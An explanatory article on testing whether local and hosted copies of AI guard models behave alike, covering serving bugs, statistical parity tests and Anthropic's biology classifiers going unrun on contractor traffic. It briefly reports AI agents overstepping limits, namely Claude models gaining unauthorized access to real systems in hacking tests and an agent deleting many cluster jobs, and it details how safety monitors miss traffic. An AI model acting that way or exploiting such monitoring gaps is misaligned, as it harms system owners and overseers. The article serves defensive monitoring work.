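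### How common such faults are

The postmortems describe mechanisms that customers could hardly have worked out from Claude's answers, such as a workaround that hid a second bug. They also show which checks ran and failed. They can't show how often such faults happen, because they cover problems that persisted until users complained. Anthropic does not publish how many serving changes it makes, and nobody can count the faults that went unnoticed. Among the known faults, Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing error.

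In an outside audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. This fits the causes Anthropic gave, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit.

Customers also depend on Anthropic's word about its intentions, because a parity test can detect a change in a hosted model but can't show whether the change was deliberate. In both postmortems, Anthropic denied reducing quality on purpose. In June 2026, it withdrew covert limits on a later model's capabilities, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. That episode is no reason to doubt the technical account of the earlier bugs.

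For compilers, some evidence goes beyond single incidents. Broune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler's, and says bugs still reach customers. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in an afternoon on AI agents that searched LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, for bugs. They found hundreds of plausible ones, many of which would make LLVM produce wrong code. These bugs could affect a model's output only if its software uses the faulty operations.

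## Anthropic's biology classifiers that did not run on contractor traffic

The serving faults of 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse. During the same months, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers returned no verdicts on one route to its models. These classifiers are supposed to block answers that would help someone make such a weapon, so this evidence comes from production safety classifiers rather than a related kind of model.

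Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that the company's biology classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the dates and figures. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic released its first models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with checks that Anthropic considers inadequate.

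### One setting with two effects

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. Messages that the classifiers would have flagged therefore never reached a reviewer (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

A company can have good reasons for turning off blocking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that some outside testers of the models' hacking abilities work with reduced safeguards because they could not otherwise measure those abilities accurately. But a company can turn off blocking and still keep a log, because a classifier can score traffic without blocking it, as Nubank's models do in shadow mode. If the internal-use setting had stopped only the blocking, the contractors would still have received answers they should not have had,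 but reviewers could have seen the flags from the first day.

### Why a count of flags would miss the gap

Many teams monitor a safety classifier by counting the inputs it flags. In this invented example, two routes carry the same amount of traffic, but the classifier runs on only one of them:

| | Customer route | Contractor route |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Requests checked** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
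| **Flags** | 40 | 0 |
| **Flags per million requests** | 40 | 0 |
| **Flags per million checks** | 40 | No value |

A dashboard that shows flags, or flags per request, makes the contractor route look safer. Only the last row shows the problem, and a team can calculate that row only if the system records every check, including those that find nothing.

Zero flags should have looked odd on a route this busy, because even working classifiers raise false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one exchange in every 100,000 would have produced about 1,330 flags over the eleven months, or roughly 120 a month. Some of the contractors were also red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers to find weaknesses), so a working classifier should have had real material to flag. An alert for "no flags this week" might have caught the gap within days. The same alert would be of little use on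 a quiet route, where a classifier that averages two flags a week will have none in about one week out of seven by chance.

A monitor may also run on only part of the traffic. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors for misbehaviour by its own models check only 0.2% of some internal traffic. If each request is sampled independently at that rate, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 harmful requests would be checked. A low count of flagged requests is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling rate.

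### A missing verdict is not a different verdict

In most of the earlier cases, both deployments classified the input, but differently, whereas here one of them did not classify it. The result can be the same, since the message passes on one route and not on the other, but the two faults behave differently.

Differences in arithmetic mostly affect inputs close to the threshold. When a classifier doesn't run, messages that would have scored 0.99 pass along with those that would have scored 0.51. Rechecking the closest decisions worked fairly well against rounding errors, but it can't help here because there are no scores to rank. A new threshold or a better-quantized model wouldn't help either.

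A parity test can also misreport a classifier that isn't running as a small difference in verdicts. Suppose a team sends the same 1,000 messages down two routes. The classifier on the first route flags 10 of them, and the classifier on the second is off. If the test counts a missing verdict as "not flagged", the flip rate is 1%, which the team might blame on quantization. If the test discards incomplete pairs, it has nothing left to compare, as with Cloudflare's two proxies. The team should report coverage, the share of inputs that received a verdict, separately from the flip rate. In this example, coverage is 100% on the first route and 0% on the second, and the flip rate is undefined.

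An outage of a hosted filter also leaves requests unchecked, but it usually ends when someone repairs the service. In this case the software was following its settings, so there was no failure to repair.

### Re-reading the transcripts

Anthropic still had transcripts of the conversations, which made a later review possible. The Next Web reports that the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn sent during the period, with a prompt telling it to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

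| Origin of the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure** | 757 | None |
| **Deliberate red-teaming** | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| **Everyone else** | 62 | 62 |
| **Total** | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff who read the 92 transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

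This is direct evidence for the 62, because people read every one. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence. Even if all 30 were harmless, a 95% confidence limit would still allow as many as 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts to be harmful. That matters only if someone used red-teaming work as a cover for real misuse, which a transcript's label can't rule out.

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, which neither The Next Web nor rud.is gives. If Sonnet 5 catches 80% of harmful transcripts, it would miss a single one one time in five, and would miss both of two one time in 25 if its errors were independent. A clean result is therefore much better evidence against widespread misuse than against a single case. However, the errors may not be independent, because a model that fails to recognize one dangerous topic will probably miss every conversation about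 it.

Anthropic could estimate the miss rate from the red-teaming transcripts. If it knows which of those exercises produced harmful biological content, it can count how many Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The estimate would probably be too low, since people paid to provoke a classifier may write more obviously harmful requests than someone with a real plan.

The Next Web describes the review as covering every human turn, while rud.is refers to "retained transcripts". The two descriptions agree only if Anthropic kept every transcript, since a review can't cover missing ones. In another incident in the same report, Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who set agents to work on a sensitive computing cluster, where one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, as rud.is notes, has no monitoring record to confirm this.

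Reading transcripts one at a time can also miss some misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives this as one reason it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, and the same reasoning applies to the contractors' conversations. A stricter review would group the transcripts by person before judging them. The published accounts of this review do not mention that step.

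### Why the review can't restore the missing verdicts

The classifiers would not necessarily have blocked 1,197 conversations. Sonnet 5 is a general language model working from a prompt, while the blocking classifiers are separate models with their own training and thresholds, so the two might label the same transcript differently.

Running today's blocking classifier over the old traffic would not show what the 2025 classifier would have decided either. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the policy for its biology classifier and retrained it, so that it now triggers on many fewer harmless requests. Anthropic would need the 2025 weights, policy, threshold and preprocessing. Perspective's users have the same problem with its old scores.

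The most important question now, though, is whether anyone received dangerous help, and reviewers may be able to answer it better with a newer or more capable model than with the old classifier. An audit of the classifier itself does need the old version. Either kind of review comes too late to withhold an answer. Re-scoring also can't reconstruct the conversations that would have taken place with the classifiers on, because a person whose request is blocked may give up or rephrase it.

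Later cybersecurity incidents show that the scope and timing of a retrospective search both matter. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It reported a fourth in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts by then. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

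### How serious was it?

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack. The gap did not affect customer traffic, and the review found no clear misuse. Most of the conversations were short, and the company argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks.

The last argument is open to dispute because short conversations don't rule out sustained use, and the average contractor had thousands of exchanges. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts the premise, because someone stuck on one problem might gain a lot from a single answer. The review supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the length of the conversations does.

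Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated this risk "very low". The company now assesses the February risk as "low" and admits that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It also concludes that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That admission is probably the most important part of the disclosure. The review can reduce concern about these 133 million exchanges, but it provides no evidence about a route that nobody has examined. thezvi thinks Anthropic is worried about the right thing, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. The full report still left thezvi with a moderately better opinion of the company, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected Anthropic to disclose them. rud.is calls an eleven-month gap that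 also disabled its own logging "not a minor incident regardless of outcome". The two readings are compatible, because the outcome seems to have been harmless even though Anthropic had no working control on this route to prevent harm.

### An inventory and a known test input

The practical remedy is to send an input that the classifier is known to flag through every route and check that it is both blocked and recorded. A daily test on the feedback platforms could have shortened the gap from eleven months to about a day. Unlike an alarm for missing flags, this test doesn't require an estimate of how common violations are, so it also works on routes that rarely produce flags.

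A test request has to use the same settings as the route's real traffic. Requests on the feedback platforms carried the internal-use setting. A test request without it would have triggered the classifier as usual, and the team would have recorded a pass for a route on which the classifier never ran.

The test also depends on a complete list of routes, and Anthropic's February assessment failed because its list was incomplete. A list drawn up from memory tends to omit the routes everyone has forgotten. A safer method is to compare the number of requests the model's servers answered with the number the classifier checked. If the servers answered 10 million requests and the classifier checked 9 million, then a million went unchecked, even if no team has listed where they came from.

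For each route, the inventory should also state which classifiers are supposed to run, because some differences are deliberate. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, as rud.is notes, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Without that record, a test could show that the two differ but not whether the difference was a mistake.

Anthropic has since announced related measures for AI agents and hacking tests, but not for the biology classifiers. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it asks outside testers to verify that their test environment is isolated before every evaluation. The second measure resembles using a known test input, because both check what the configuration does instead of relying on an assumption about it.

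## How to test a local and a hosted deployment for parity

To test whether two running copies of a classifier agree, a team has to send the same inputs to both and compare the results. Sending a known violation along every route shows only whether a classifier is running there. Suppose a company runs a guard model on its own server and plans to move live traffic to a hosted copy. It treats the local copy as the reference deployment because it chose its threshold of 0.50 there and can inspect every stage. Most published tests of hosted copies concern chat models, so they show what can go wrong with a guard model but not how often.

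### Record what each copy runs

The team first writes a manifest, a list of everything that could affect a verdict. In the invented case, it looks like this:

| | Local copy | Hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Hash of each file | Model name and date |
| **Tokenizer and chat template** | Hash of each file | "Default" |
| **Policy** | 14 categories, saved as text | Not stated |
| **Number format** | bf16 | Not stated |
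| **Engine** | Transformers, version recorded | vLLM, version not stated |
| **Choice of token** | Greedy | Greedy, set in each request |
| **Conversation limit** | 8,192 tokens | Not stated |
| **Threshold** | 0.50 | 0.50, applied by the company |

Each gap in the right-hand column is something to ask the host about and, if the two deployments give different results, a possible cause. A hash of the weights is not enough to confirm that they match, because the tokenizer and template are in separate files and can change independently.

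The engine's version matters too. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discusses a maths benchmark on which Microsoft's hosted copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open chat model from OpenAI, scored 80.0%, while several other hosts scored 93.3%. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the gap arose because an old version of vLLM ignored the customer's reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at "medium". After the fix, Microsoft's copy also scored 93.3%.

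### Choose the test inputs

The team removes duplicates from its logs so that a scam message that appears 500 times counts as one test. It then draws 10,000 messages at random, with the conversations around them. From a separate part of the logs, it takes the 200 messages that the local copy scores closest to 0.50.

It also writes a few hundred difficult inputs by hand. Some are long conversations with a violation at the start, in the middle or at the end. Others cover every language its users write in. Some are malformed, with empty turns, broken emoji or stray control characters.

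The random sample estimates how often users will get a different verdict, while the low-margin probe set, like the one Rane built, is better at detecting changes. The handwritten inputs test for faults that change what the model receives, such as truncation. The team should report the three results separately, because a combined flip rate would not describe any real traffic.

### Run each copy against itself

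Next, the team runs each copy twice on the same inputs, with any verdict caching turned off. It spreads the hosted requests over several days and many sessions so that they don't all reach the same server. In the invented example, the local copy gives the same verdicts both times, while the hosted copy's verdict changes between runs on 12 of the 10,000 messages.

That number limits how many flips the hosted copy's randomness can explain. Suppose the hosted copy flags a certain message with probability *q*, and the local copy always gives the hosted copy's more common verdict. Two hosted runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The local and hosted copies disagree with probability equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is never more than 2*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.1, two hosted runs disagree with probability 0.18, and the local and hosted copies disagree with probability 0.10.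 If the copies differed only in this randomness, the team should therefore expect no more than about 12 flips between them.

### Count the flips in each direction

The comparison of the two copies finds 60 flips:

| | Hosted copy flags | Hosted copy does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Local copy flags** | 955 | 45 |
| **Local copy does not flag** | 15 | 8,985 |

The flip rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46% to 0.77%. The share of messages flagged falls from 10.0% to 9.7%, which looks like noise. A standard chi-square test that treated the two flag rates as coming from unrelated samples would give about 0.5, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

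McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores the 9,940 messages on which the copies agree and asks whether the flips are evenly split between the two directions. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15} = 15$$

If both directions were equally likely, a value this high would occur about once in 10,000 tests. The hosted copy is more lenient on this traffic. If there are only a few flips, the team should use the exact binomial version of the test. Five flips in the same direction would give a p-value of 0.06, and six would give 0.03.

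McNemar's test measures whether the disagreement leans one way, not whether the copies have parity. If the 60 flips had split 30 and 30, the test statistic would be 0 even though just as many users got a different verdict. The team also needs the flip rate to know how much the copies disagree.

A single tolerance for all flips can also hide the more serious kind, where the hosted copy lets through messages that the local copy flags. The 45 messages that flipped this way are 4.5% of everything the local copy flags. The 15 that the hosted copy would block are only 0.17% of the messages that the local copy passes. Suppose the team decided before the test to accept up to 3% in the first direction and 0.5% in the second. The hosted copy fails the first limit, since the confidence interval for that rate is 3.3% to 6.0%, and meets the second. It would have passed a single limit of 1% on the overall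 flip rate.

The deployments pass only if the upper end of the interval is below the tolerance. "No significant difference" is not enough, because a test with very few inputs will nearly always produce that result. People should also read the 60 messages, which takes about an hour, because the local copy may be the one that is wrong.

Even a test with no flips leaves some uncertainty. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

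$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.03%. Rane's limits for the fp32 conversions follow the same rule.

The same rule shows why random traffic is a poor test of rare violations. If the local copy flagged 10 of 10,000 messages and the hosted copy flagged the same 10, the hosted copy could still be missing up to 26% of such messages. (This is the exact figure, since 3/*n* is too rough for so few inputs.) A team that sees few violations should therefore add a separate random sample of messages that the local copy has flagged in the past. About 100 of them with no flips would support a 3% tolerance.

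### Find the first stage that differs

For each flip, the team compares the two copies stage by stage: the bytes or token numbers that enter the model, then the logits, the score and the verdict. The first stage that differs narrows the search. Suppose the host agrees to return token numbers and logits for the 60 messages:

| First difference | Flips | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Token numbers** | 41 | The host drops the oldest turns of 33 long conversations and removes an emoji from 8 messages |
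| **Logits** | 17 | All have scores close to 0.50 |
| **Verdict** | 2 | Both scores are exactly 0.50, which one program flags and the other passes |

All 33 long conversations are among the 45 that the hosted copy wrongly let through. Without them, 12 flips remain in that direction and 15 in the other, and McNemar's statistic is 0.33. The 12 are 1.2% of the messages that the local copy flags, with an upper limit of 2.1%, so the hosted copy would now pass. The team should confirm this on a new sample after the host fixes the fault, because the team used the old sample to find it.

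For the 17 flips in the second row, the team changes one part of the local copy at a time, first the engine and then the number format, until the copy reproduces the hosted verdicts. Kasa and colleagues distinguish settings that an operator fixes for a whole deployment, such as the number format, from those that vary between requests, such as batch size. If a flip returns every time the team resends the message, a fixed setting is more likely the cause, but if it returns only some of the time, the team should look at batching and routing.

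Each swap also needs a control. In an exploratory test on quantized image models, Rane returned one type of operation at a time to floating point. On DeiT, the most effective of these swaps repaired 55% of the flips. Rebuilding the model with a different calibration sample repaired 46%, so the 55% is weak evidence that those operations caused the flips. Swaps can also create flips, so the team should rerun some messages that did not flip.

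vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a real search of this kind. An engineer was running Kimi K2, an open chat model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in vLLM. The engineer used Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test of 4,000 requests that checks tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM copy made 218.

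The engineer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to a lower-level interface that bypasses vLLM's templating. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that the tokenizer's code declared by name, so it silently discarded the one that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Llama Guard's template ends with the same kind of marker.

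A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed that list into the prompt as code. A handwritten test input with an empty turn would be an easy way to check for this.

After the repairs, 1,007 of the vLLM copy's 1,325 tool calls were valid, according to the post's results table (its text gives 971). The copy's decisions about when to call a tool matched those of Moonshot's service with an F1 score of 83.57%, close to the 84% the service scored when compared with itself. But the other 318 calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with extra software. A local copy of a guard model could likewise have the right weights and template but lack a filter that the host adds.

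### When the host returns only labels or text

If a host returns only verdicts, the team can still count flips, run McNemar's test, and use the local scores to look for a cause. Flips on messages with local scores from 0.47 to 0.53 suggest rounding, while flips at 0.98 suggest that the hosted model received a different input or is a different model. To look for a length limit, the team can put an obvious violation after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of harmless text and see where the hosted copy stops flagging it. A host that bills by the token may also report the prompt's token count, and if that differs from the local count, the two models received different inputs.

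For chat models, outside testers have to compare longer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Their test collects several answers to each prompt from the hosted service and from a reference copy, at a temperature of 1. It then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If *k* is the average count for pairs of answers to the same prompt, the test calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

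$$\mathrm{MMD} = k_{\text{reference}} + k_{\text{hosted}} - 2\,k_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two hosted answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches a hosted one at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas identical models would give about 0. The test estimates how large a distance chance alone produces by repeatedly comparing two sets of answers from the reference.

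With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it would miss such a change about a quarter of the time. Its power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit copies was much lower.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, even though the tests accepted either a 32-bit or a 16-bit copy as a match. Perplexity's copies failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies' services today.

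The method adds little for a guard model that answers with one word. If the reference answers "unsafe" with probability *p* and the hosted copy with probability *q*, the formula reduces to 2(*p* − *q*)². At a temperature of 0, each probability is 0 or 1, so the average over all messages is twice the flip rate.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both a maths and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result applies only to the samples tested.

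A tester who has the model's weights can use a more sensitive method. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and check each token. At a temperature of 0, the host should have picked the trusted copy's most probable token. If it didn't, the score is the gap between the trusted copy's logits for that token and the one the host picked. For instance, if the trusted copy gives "safe" a logit of 1.6 and "unsafe" 1.2, and the host answered "unsafe", the score is 0.4. Rounding could explain a gap that small but is unlikely to explain a gap of 8. At higher temperatures, the host and the tester have to use the same random seed.

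Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly. By averaging the scores over 300 tokens, they could identify 4-bit copies of the model almost perfectly. Detecting a key-value cache stored in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The Rank-based Uniformity Test, another method from 2025, compares each hosted answer with about 100 reference answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that it does not reliably detect 8-bit models.

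The tester first has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues measured normal variation by running the correct model on different graphics cards and engines. For one Qwen model, the Transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did. They left Transformers out of their main baseline but say users must decide whether to accept such a difference.

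The method can't test a closed model such as OpenAI's moderation model, because nobody outside the company has the weights. A dishonest host could also evade the test by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0. The 300-token figure comes from chat answers, and a guard model produces only a few tokens per request. Since most of its verdicts aren't close, a tester would probably need more than 300 requests.

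### Checks that model makers publish

Some developers of open models now publish tests for the companies that host them. Moonshot AI's verifier sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the two make tool calls on the same requests, as an F1 score, and what share of the host's calls have a valid format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

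| Model and host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| **K2 Thinking, Fireworks** | At least 73% | 100% |
| **K2 Thinking, Google Vertex** | At least 73% | 85.76% |
| **K2 Thinking, Chutes** | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| **K2 0905, Together** | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| **K2 0905, Groq** | 69.52% | 100% |
| **K2 0905, Nebius** | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq's copy made only valid calls, but often on different requests from Moonshot's service. Together's copy made calls on largely the same requests as Moonshot's service, but some of those calls were invalid. A test that checked only whether calls were valid would have approved Groq's copy, and a test that checked only which requests led to calls would have approved Together's.

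Moonshot AI chose the pass marks by running its own service repeatedly. Runs of K2 Thinking agreed with each other only 76% on average, so the company set the mark at 73%. For K2 0905, the average was 84% and the mark 80%. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, but the test is coarse, because a fault that lowers a host's score by one or two points can pass. A guard model with greedy decoding should give far more consistent outputs, which would allow a much stricter mark.

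Moonshot AI's newer test, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, has six parts, which test for different faults. The first checks that the host enforces settings such as temperature, because many of the poor results that users reported came from wrong settings. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks image handling, and a second visual test covers preprocessing more thoroughly. Another part uses long maths answers, which expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers can miss. The remaining parts test tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

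OpenAI's *Cookbook* includes a developer guide called *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, dated 11 August 2025. OpenAI also published a compatibility test that, as Willison notes, helps hosts check details such as their tool-calling templates. An outside company, Artificial Analysis, tested different hosts on the maths benchmark on which Microsoft's copy did badly. In the first run, scores for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%, and the lowest was for a host that sells heavily compressed models. By 20 August 2025, Groq's score had risen from 86.7% to 93.3%, while Amazon's had fallen from 83.3% to 80.0%.

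The benchmark has only 30 questions, so each wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 points. It is also slow to run. In Willison's *TIL*, evaluating the smaller gpt-oss-20b on a laptop took about 3.5 hours, with each question asked eight times.

None of these tests covers safety verdicts. Willison would like developers to publish test cases for each model but points out that chat models don't answer consistently enough for a simple comparison. A guard model's developer could do this more easily by publishing a few hundred messages with their exact token IDs and expected scores. A host could use them to check its template in minutes, and so could customers where the service returns scores.

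### Keep checking after launch

A parity test shows how closely the two deployments matched on the day the team ran it. To keep the result current, the company can use shadow traffic, which means sending a copy of some live requests to the second deployment. Nubank does this before a launch. If the company handles a million messages a day, copying 1% of them gives 10,000 pairs of results daily, as many as in the original test.

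When messages must stay on a phone, the company can't use shadow traffic, but it can send the probe set to the phone in an app update. The phone runs the probes on its own copy of the classifier and returns only the scores, which contain nothing the user wrote. This also tests the real handset, including its chip and software version.

The team should send its known violations and the 200 low-margin probes along every route each day. If it treats any result with a p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, chance alone will produce about 18 alarms a year on each route. Requiring a second, independent run to fail as well reduces that to about one.

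A release gate applies the same checks before a change reaches users. The quick ones should come first:

| Check before release | Block the release if |
|---|---|
| **Manifest** | Anything has changed that the team did not plan to change |
| **Known violations** | Any passes, or has no record |
| **Token numbers on the handwritten inputs** | Any differ from the reference |
| **Low-margin probes** | More flip than when the reference runs against itself |
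| **Random sample and past violations** | The upper limit in either direction exceeds its tolerance |

A failure on the low-margin probes does not have to block the release. A planned move to 8-bit precision will almost certainly change the classifier's decisions on some of them, and the larger samples then show whether the change is acceptable. The release gate should cover new templates, policies and data files as well as new weights. The company may not learn in advance of a change to a hosted copy, so it has to rely on the daily checks to detect it.

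Some differences call for a new threshold, but the team should first rule out a fault in the input. In the case of the dropped turns, lowering the threshold might have restored the old flag rate, but the hosted copy would still have missed threats that depended on the earlier conversation, and it would have flagged more harmless messages in their place. If the input is correct and the hosted copy's scores are slightly lower throughout, the team can use labelled messages to choose a hosted threshold that meets the same target for missed violations or false alarms. It should then test that threshold on different messages, since a threshold nearly always looks best on the messages used to choose it.

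### Exact agreement or a tolerance

Token IDs, policy text and the rule for a score that equals the threshold should match exactly in both deployments. None of these involves rounding, so exact agreement is easy to achieve and any unplanned difference is a mistake.

Identical scores are harder to get. Both copies need the same weights file, engine and kernels, and usually the same type of chip. Batch-invariant kernels slow down large batches, and a host may not offer them. Kasa and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between speed, accuracy and consistent results, because batching, quantization and reduced precision make a service faster but allow its scores to vary. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a tester with the same hardware and deterministic software can run the model once and check that the results are equal, with no need for statistics.

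Making the two deployments produce exactly the same scores may be worth the effort when two copies check each other, or when an auditor has to reproduce an old decision. It also helps engineers, because any changed score then indicates a real change in the system. For appeals, it is simpler to save the original score and verdict with the manifest, so that a reviewer doesn't need to recreate them.

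For most live moderation, it is enough for the two deployments' scores to agree within a tolerance. A message that scores 0.501 on one copy and 0.499 on the other is a close decision on both, and a company that needs one consistent answer can send such messages to a single reference deployment. The tolerance should be much tighter for serious categories and wherever users can choose which deployment checks their messages.
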